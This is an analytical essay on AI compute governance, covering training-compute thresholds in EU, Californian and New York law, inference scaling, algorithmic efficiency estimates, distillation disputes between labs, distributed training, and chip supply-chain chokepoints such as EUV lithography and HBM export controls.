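In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Training compute is related to what a model can do, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. A regulator can use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide what to do based on better evidence. The alternatives are closer to the actual risk but harder to measure. Tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, can only be run once there is a model to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise has regulators use compute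 only to decide which models get further scrutiny and some precautionary safety measures.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks compute is too poor a proxy for risk to base rules on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between the two is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted". Developers can improve a model by distillation, or by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without adding much to its training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute but can change what a model does. According to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), people could already use existing models for harmful activities, even though every model the paper examined was below the American threshold.

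The filter defence only partly answers this criticism. The closer review that is supposed to correct the filter's mistakes happens only for models above the compute threshold. The developer of a harmless model above it has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork, which is tolerable, but a dangerous model below it gets no such review. The EU partly fixes this by letting the AI Office designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California considered and dropped a weaker remedy, under which the attorney general would have had to ask the legislature to extend the law. Under the current Californian and New York laws, the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no frontier duties for that model, whatever it can do.

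Hooker's objection is even stronger when a threshold is used to stop development, not just to filter models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds for pausing AI development, on the grounds that tests cannot account for every possible risk. A developer that had to stop at the threshold would lose the whole project even if its model were harmless.

Both sides agree that the numbers need regular revision. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's threshold every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are above it. How to revise a threshold depends on what it is for. Raising it as training runs grow keeps the list of developers short, but a model released a few years later could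 then escape scrutiny despite having the same abilities as one that needed it in 2026.

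## Does the argument still hold as AI methods change?

The case for governing AI through its producers fits how developers worked in about 2023, when most of their effort went into one large training run and the finished model took little compute to run. They now spend far more compute on each answer. Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less compute than it did, companies train models on the outputs of their competitors' models, and researchers are looking for ways to split a training run between many sites. These developments weaken rules that apply only above a set number of training FLOP. Controls on the supply of chips hold up better, because the new methods still need chips, and generating long answers takes many of them.

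### More compute for each answer

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored better on a difficult mathematics test when OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning after its initial training, and also when the finished model used more compute on each problem (inference scaling).

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference at deployment, for customers' tasks, or during training, to produce material that the next version learns from.

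At deployment, using more inference per task mainly reduces the number of copies a developer can run on the same chips. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, a cluster that could handle a million short tasks at once can handle only 10,000. Ord notes that this can also be seen as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly.

Slowness may not matter much to someone with a single task. The four-accelerator server that ran V4-Flash generated 89 tokens per second for one client, so an answer of 1,000 tokens took about 11 seconds. An answer 100 times as long would take about 19 minutes. Running one copy therefore still takes little compute, but a company that wants its model to do the work of thousands of employees needs many chips.

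Ord concludes that stolen weights become less valuable to a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale, since the thief still has to pay for inference. Open-weight models lose some of their importance for the same reason. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and inference scaling lets more models provide them.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares several techniques for replacing training compute with inference compute and finds that how much training compute can be saved this way depends on the task.

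| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with several steps of reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

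The last row relies on repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Repeated attempts help only if someone can easily identify a correct one, for example by running tests on a computer program. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen such large savings only in coding and formal mathematics.

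In tests of programs that play the board game Hex, weaker programs could make up for a tenfold cut in training with about 40 times as much search during the game, but near perfect play, extra search no longer made up for less training. These estimates predate reasoning models, and developers have since found better ways to use long answers. OpenAI's o3, for instance, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

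This is a serious problem for a training threshold. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of his analysis, offers a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By that rule, 10,000 times the inference is equivalent to about 630 times the training compute, so a model trained well below the EU's threshold could perform like one trained above California's. Ord cautions that with many techniques, extra inference eventually stops helping, so this is an upper range for favourable tasks.

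*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, and notes that it matched o1's reported performance. The comparison doesn't show how much of R1's ability came from long answers and how much from its training, but a regulator who looked only at training compute would have missed the model either way.

The best remedy is to change the tests. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget that customers can use. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. He also considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models later trained for long reasoning, though he concedes this would complicate the rules.

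Caparelli Piochi adds that when a model works as an agent, its total inference compute can far exceed its training compute. This is plausible across all of an agent's tasks, but not for a single task. Training DeepSeek-V3 took as much compute as using it on 44 trillion tokens. An agent that made 300 calls of 100,000 tokens each on a task would use 30 million tokens, so it would take about 1.5 million such tasks to equal the compute of the training run.

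### From one training run to the whole stock of chips

If good answers need a lot of inference, the amount of work a country can get from AI depends on how many chips it has and how much compute each task takes, even if model weights are free. Limiting the number of chips a country can buy or make then limits how much it can use AI, as well as what it can train. Inference scaling can therefore strengthen the case for hardware controls while weakening training thresholds.

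Training works best with all the chips in one data centre, but inference can run in many smaller ones, so many more companies can supply it. Ord expects this to make chip export controls, data centre monitoring and identity checks on cloud customers less effective.

This is a strong objection to any policy that depends on watching large sites. It is weaker against a limit on total chip supply, because a hundred small data centres need as many chips as one large one with the same total capacity. But smuggling becomes more useful, because a smuggler who brings in a few hundred chips at a time can use each batch for inference immediately, without first collecting enough for a training run.

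*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. That monitoring would help with a system that has to run for months on thousands of chips, but it would offer little protection against a harmful task that one server could finish in a week.

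Expensive inference may also have a benefit. Each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to run, and Ord thinks the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. Governments and safety researchers could then study these systems before companies found it worthwhile to use them widely.

### More inference inside training

Reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model on practice tasks, can use a large part of the compute for training. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its initial training. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning took roughly 10^26 FLOP and says it does not seem to have improved performance much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient for frontier models.

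The compute used for reinforcement learning supports the claim that training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. Training thresholds also still largely work. California and New York count reinforcement learning towards the total, and Ord interprets the EU's law the same way, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by moving compute from one stage of training to another.

His greater concern is that a company could improve its models quickly without anyone outside noticing. AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go, shows how this might work:

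1. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program consults the network thousands of times to look ahead, and finds better moves than the network would alone.
3. Training teaches the network to suggest those better moves directly.
4. The search starts again with the improved network.

After playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, its final network reached 3,055.

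Go has clear rules and a definite winner, while most tasks people give a language model have neither. Ord thinks the method might soon reach a limit or work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. In October 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had made it work for language models. If it did work, the compute would count toward the EU's threshold, but Ord notes that oversight starts only when the company puts the model on the EU market. New York's rule on summaries of internal risks would be more useful here.

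### Cheaper training

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data also contribute to it. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln r years.

Estimates of r differ a great deal. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated it at about 3, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed in initial training to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates r at about 3, by tracking the prices of open-weight models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

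Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one score for each model. They assume that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that factor is about 6 per year.

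The weak point is the estimate of k, which is based on three families of Meta's Llama models with only four models in each. If k is too low, the formula attributes to algorithms progress that came from compute. The two older families imply a yearly factor of 4 or 5, and the newest implies 20. The range across all three is 1 to 50.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of ability, it tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach it so far. That amount falls by a factor of 16 per year in the median trend and 60 in a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance of a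 figure between 2 and 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that trend lines for how fast better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability often rest on a handful of models. They have occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold reduction per year. Its best guess is a 10-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Anson Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next.

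| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1 year | 3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

DeepSeek-V3, published at the end of 2024, used 2.664 million chip-hours in its main stage of training. A server with eight of the same chips provides about 70,000 chip-hours a year, so the requirement would have to fall 38-fold before one server could train an equally good model in that time. This would take 3.3 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, and two years if it fell by a factor of 6. On the middle estimate, anyone with one such server and the necessary skill could by now train a model of that quality.

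The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a single legal threshold cannot track both the leading developers and a fixed level of ability. Over three years, a threshold meant to cover only the leaders would have to rise by a factor of 125, while one meant to cover the same abilities would have to fall by a factor of 216 if algorithms became six times as efficient each year.

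Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training need not let everyone catch up with the leaders. They describe two effects:

- An access effect: over time, it costs less to train a model to a given performance, so more people can do it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
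- A performance effect: the same budget buys a better model than before, and this applies to the largest budgets too.

The leaders can thus use each improvement to go further while others reach the leaders' previous level. The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling. Once a program recognises nearly all handwritten digits correctly, for example, a richer developer can't do much better.

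Later data mostly support them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier, where compute had grown almost 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. The compute needed to score 15%, after correction for guessing, on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But this was a low score on one test, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may not fall at the same speed.

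Small developers may also gain less than large developers from some discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from changes that help larger training runs more, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If so, a ban on large runs would slow the progress that makes small runs more capable. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

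Researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they had the chips for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term shortage of compute could lead researchers to develop better methods for small runs. Export controls could have this effect on the country they target.

Frontier models can still require a great deal of compute as training gets cheaper, but controls on them will work only for a limited time. The last column of the table shows how long a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would take to reach the leader's present abilities. Cheaper chips would shorten that time. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use it to prepare defences, but acknowledge that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have the advantage even against people with better models.

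Barnett is more pessimistic about the interval. To prevent dangerous models permanently, a government would have to keep lowering its threshold, monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and restrict research into more efficient training. If a single consumer graphics card could train such a model, he thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

### Learning from another model's answers

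In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model, the student, can learn a good way of solving a problem from the first, the teacher, without discovering it by trial and error. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

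Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil those models through paid services. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

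On 8 September, US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which has previously denied building its models this way (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). Newer claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for them.

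The companies making these accusations compete with the firms they accuse, and the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the student models learned. The Indian Express article *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* reports that many experts consider the claims overblown, although Chinese firms have most likely distilled American systems to some extent.

If the 16 million exchanges in the February figure averaged 10,000 tokens, they came to about 160 billion tokens, or half a percent of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Flash. That could be enough to teach a model to write code or use tools better, but not to replace the initial training in which a model learns language and facts.

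Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is partly right, since training the student model still takes chips. But the teacher model's ability is the most expensive part, and the chips that produce its answers belong to the American company or its cloud provider. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, concludes that distillation could undercut American chip curbs even though it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

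Distillation therefore weakens the claim that a developer needs a lot of compute to get close to the frontier. It does less to help anyone lead, because a teacher model has to exist first. The teacher's owner also has the most direct defence, since it can check customers' identities and close accounts. But one company's safeguards achieve little if a comparable teacher is available elsewhere. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data that distillers collected by 90–99%, but also that the restrictions reportedly pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI.

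Account checks are useless for an open-weight model, because the user has the model itself. It therefore matters how long it takes for somebody to publish weights as good as those of the best closed models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took just under 10^25 FLOP to train. If Ord's figure for Grok 4 is right and the two stages of its training used about equal compute, Grok 4 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or twenty times as much. At the rates in the table, compute alone would put V4-Pro between nine months and 2.7 years behind a model that used twenty times the compute with equally good methods.

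The actual lag can be shorter. Epoch AI observes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, and DeepSeek published the weights of its model, R1. This is a single case on particular tests, but if open-weight developers can repeat it, a government that keeps a rival from training a frontier model may delay the rival's access to similar abilities by less than a year. The rival would still need enough chips to use the downloaded model widely.

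### Training across many sites

Large training runs are easy to find partly because developers put the chips close together. After every step of ordinary training, the chips have to combine the updates they computed from different batches of data. For a model the size of V3, one full set of updates at 16 bits per parameter is about 1,340 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes around 18 minutes, which is far too slow if the chips have to wait each time.

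To reduce communication between sites, distributed training methods let each site work alone for many steps before exchanging updates, and compress what it sends. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because separate sites can generate attempts and return only the results, though they need updated model weights from time to time.

At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 34,000 chips running for 100 days. If developers could split the run without losing efficiency, they could use 340 sites with 100 chips each. No single site would look like a frontier data centre, and each might be too small for a government to require its registration.

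Barnett suggests that future techniques might make it possible to train a dangerous model in this way, and he considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would help because a site that cannot hold the whole model has to exchange data with other sites much more often. They could also lower the size threshold for monitoring, ask internet providers to look for the regular bursts of traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for the operators. Each response has drawbacks. For example, a lower threshold would cover many more owners of ordinary clusters, and a competent developer might be able to disguise the traffic.

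Detectability, on which Sastry and colleagues rated compute highly, is the property most at risk. The developer in this example still has to obtain 34,000 chips, and probably more, because slow connections leave chips idle some of the time. Barnett expects it to be considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the few factories that make them than to find chips already sold and distributed.

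## Which steps in making AI chips can be controlled, and by whom?

AI chip factories are one stage in a long supply chain whose most important companies are in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A government can use a stage as a chokepoint only if that stage's suppliers are subject to its laws or those of a cooperating state.

### From design to data centre

Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, goes through these steps:

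1. Nvidia's engineers design the circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA.
2. Nvidia sends the design to TSMC, which is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others.
3. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines print the patterns with light, and other tools add material, etch it away and inspect the result.
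4. TSMC cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. The share that work is the yield.
5. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need to work at full speed.
6. In packaging, TSMC joins two large logic dies, which do the calculations, to eight stacks of HBM.
7. Other companies assemble the finished chips into servers, for example 72 to a rack.
8. A cloud company installs the racks in a data centre and rents them out.

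HBM and packaging are difficult for related reasons. To make a stack of HBM, the manufacturer grinds several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, until they are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and connects them with copper wires that run vertically through the silicon. The stacks then sit beside the logic dies on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of very fine wires. According to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Designers therefore add computing power by putting more dies in each package.

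Each part added to a package is another chance for it to fail. If a factory attached each of ten parts correctly 99% of the time, about one package in ten would fail, and the good parts inside it would be lost too.

### Who supplies each step

TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). This figure covers all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher. The HBM figures come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and the lithography figures come from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for tighter controls. The cloud shares come from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and cover all cloud infrastructure, of which AI services make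 up about a third.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Market share | State with jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Most of the market between them | United States; Germany for Siemens EDA's parent company |
| AI chip design | Nvidia; also AMD, Google and Huawei | Nvidia had over 90% of data-centre graphics chips in 2023 | United States; China for Huawei |
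| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography machines | ASML; also Nikon | ASML about 90% | Netherlands; Japan |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Differs for each type of tool | United States; Japan |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% | Taiwan; South Korea; China |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% (rounded) | South Korea; United States for Micron |
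| Packaging | TSMC; also JCET, Tongfu and Huatian | TSMC leads for the most advanced AI chips | Taiwan; China |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Spread over many companies | Taiwan; United States |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 26%, 19%, 16% | United States |

Nvidia has a smaller share of all AI chips than of graphics chips, because companies such as Google design other types. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, which gives a rough idea of its current share of AI chips.

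A state can also claim authority over companies outside its borders. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States extends its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's machines, for instance, use light sources from Cymer, a company in California. The American Enterprise Institute suggests applying the rule to lithography machines as a last resort if the Netherlands and Japan do not tighten their own controls.

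Market share measures sales, which can be a poor guide to what a company can make. SMIC, China's largest foundry, sells almost as much as Samsung's foundry business, but its most advanced chips are well behind Samsung's. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

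Market shares can also change quickly without changing which government has jurisdiction. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% in a single quarter, while Samsung's rose by twelve points. Both companies are South Korean, so their government still has authority over more than four fifths of the market.

### Four tests of a useful chokepoint

A step is a useful chokepoint to the extent that it passes four tests:

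- **Few suppliers.** The government has to supervise only a handful of companies.
- **No near substitute.** Buyers cannot get similar results with another product.
- **Long time to replicate.** A country that loses access needs many years to build its own supply.
- **Cooperating governments.** Every state with a major supplier applies similar rules.

The ratings below are judgements about how well each step would serve a government that wants to keep advanced AI chips from China in late 2026.

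| Step | Few suppliers | No near substitute | Long time to replicate | Cooperating governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI chip design | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| EUV machines | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Immersion DUV machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Other chipmaking tools | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Advanced foundry | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
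| HBM | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Packaging | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Server assembly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cloud rental | No | Partly | No | Partly |

EUV machines do well on all four. Sastry and colleagues point out that they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Their weak point is that older immersion DUV machines can partly replace them. SMIC uses these to make fairly advanced chips by printing some layers several times, which costs more. ASML still sells many immersion machines to China, so the governments concerned are only partly using that chokepoint.

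Chip design is a much weaker chokepoint than Nvidia's market share suggests. Huawei already designs AI chips and mainly lacks a factory that can make them as well as TSMC can. Refusing to sell it Nvidia chips therefore achieves little unless foundries also refuse its orders, which they can do only if they know who the customer is. Huawei ordered from TSMC through another company, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies this way, in violation of the export controls.

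High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three suppliers in two cooperating countries, and they cannot expand quickly. *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the main new memory factories will not start production until 2028. It also reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times that of a year earlier, mostly because of higher prices. But the Chinese firm CXMT already has large DRAM factories that it can convert. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI show its HBM capacity rising from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. HBM may therefore be a strong chokepoint for a few years and then weaken.

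Governments have only partly coordinated their controls on the tools for making HBM. American export controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical holes in memory dies, but not similar machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron. A Chinese buyer can buy from Tokyo Electron instead, and Lam loses the sale. The controls don't cover most of the machines that align and bond the layers.

Three American companies have 61% of the cloud rental market, but anyone with enough chips and electricity can become a supplier. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that SpaceX/xAI (3%) and Anthropic (2%) have entered the global top ten. Both develop frontier models, so a government that relied on cloud companies to police AI developers would partly be relying on the developers themselves.

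### Banning chips or banning the tools that make them

A ban on chip sales reduces the buyer's supply immediately, but it is hard to enforce. A million AI chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, which smugglers can divide into as many shipments as they like. HBM is even easier to hide. Patel and colleagues describe distributors who sent it to China attached to chips that did not work.

Lithography machines are few and large by comparison. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines of the relevant type in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that close to 90 of them went to China. An EUV machine costs $150–400 million and has over 100,000 parts. Smugglers could try to bring one in in pieces, but they would still have to assemble it and keep it running. However, a ban on new machines does not affect chips already sold or stop machines already delivered from making more.

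Suppose a country has 2 million AI chips (all numbers in this example are invented). It imports 1 million a year and makes another 200,000 on 100 machines, or 2,000 per machine. At the end of each year it buys 50 more machines. If foreign governments ban chip sales to it, smugglers still bring in 100,000 a year. For simplicity, no chips or machines wear out.

| | New chips in year 1 | New chips in year 4 | Total chips after four years |
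|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 7.4 million |
| Ban on chips | 0.3 million | 0.6 million | 3.8 million |
| Ban on tools | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 6.8 million |
| Both | 0.3 million | 0.3 million | 3.2 million |

The ban on chips cuts the first year's supply by three quarters, while the ban on tools has no effect that year. But if the country can still buy tools, its own production gradually replaces the lost imports. By the tenth year it has 550 machines and gets 1.2 million new chips a year, including smuggled chips. That is as many as it would have had in the first year without a ban. With both bans, its supply stays at 0.3 million a year.

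Governments could reduce production further by stopping maintenance. Immersion machines need specialised servicing about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often does this work in China. If servicing stopped and a fifth of the machines failed each year, the 100 machines in the example would make about 100,000 chips in the fourth year.

Advance warning has the opposite effect. Suppose the country expects the ban on tools and buys three years' worth of machines before it starts. With 250 machines, it makes 500,000 chips a year from the beginning. Without a ban, its production would have grown from 200,000 chips in the first year to 800,000 in the seventh. In both cases, the cumulative total after seven years is 3.5 million chips. Until then, the ban would have increased the cumulative total, provided the country had the factories and staff to use the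 extra machines.

Buyers stockpile when controls are announced before they take full effect. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between, more than half of the 13 million that China stockpiled.

### Why the bottleneck moves

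A chip needs all its parts, so the scarcest one determines how many chips a company can finish. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The number of finished chips is therefore the smallest of these three quantities:

- the number of working logic dies divided by 2
- the number of HBM stacks divided by 8
- the number of chips that the packaging lines can complete

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would have enough logic dies for over 5 million of these chips in 2026, but that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 chips. On those figures, a new control on logic dies would not have reduced output unless it cut their supply by more than 95%, whereas every eight stacks of smuggled HBM would have allowed Huawei to finish another chip.

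If CXMT then made ten times as much HBM, there would be enough for 2.5 million chips. But if the packaging lines could complete only 1 million, packaging would limit production, and the other 12 million stacks would be left unused until capacity grew. A government could then limit output more by controlling packaging tools than by cutting the HBM supply slightly further.

Huawei's AI chip production was first limited by SMIC's trouble making enough working dies, and dies from TSMC made up the shortfall in 2024 and 2025. The bottleneck then shifted to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as SMIC's production grew. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will supply HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2026, close to Patel and colleagues' forecast.

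Yet Huawei will probably make about six times that many. Roughly a third of its AI chips will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and half will use a cheaper, slower type of memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei uses this memory in a chip designed mainly for reading prompts, which needs less memory speed than writing answers. The HBM shortage has therefore limited the uses of many of the chips more than their number.

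Epoch AI expects the constraint to start shifting by 2028 from the supply of memory to the weakness of each chip. It compares Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, and breaks the difference in total computing power into two factors:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
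| Total computing power (the product) | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Memory is still the slightly larger gap in 2028, but it is shrinking while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows. Huawei could respond by putting more logic dies in each package for the same amount of memory, which might make SMIC's output the limit again. The packages would also be larger and more complicated, so packaging yields could become a problem, although Chinese companies have decades of experience with packaging.

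The American Enterprise Institute has proposed a ban on selling immersion machines to China. It estimates that the machines already there can almost certainly print all the logic dies that Huawei wants for 2026, so a ban would hardly have affected that year's output. A ban could still matter by 2028 or later, when logic dies may be scarce again, and it could also affect memory factories, which use immersion machines. Because a ban on tools takes years to work, governments have to impose it before the step that uses those tools becomes a bottleneck, relying on forecasts that may be wrong.

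## How does EUV lithography work, and why does only one company sell the machines?

Lithography is the step of chipmaking that prints the circuit pattern. The machine directs light at a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a smaller image of that pattern onto a silicon wafer. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a material that changes chemically where light hits it. The factory develops the coating, which removes part of it, and etches the areas left uncovered. Then it starts on the next layer. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a logic chip of the 7-nanometre generation. ASML's *Strategic report* says that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

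Most layers don't need EUV. Factories that own EUV machines use them for the finest layers and print the coarser ones with older DUV machines.

### The smallest feature a machine can print

Light spreads out as it passes a fine pattern, so below a certain size neighbouring lines blur together. The rule for that size is the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* explains:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

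- CD, the "critical dimension", is the width of the smallest feature.
- λ is the wavelength of the light.
- NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect.
- k1 depends on the rest of the process, such as the photoresist and the way the light falls on the mask. Chipmakers can lower it with better methods, but not below 0.25.

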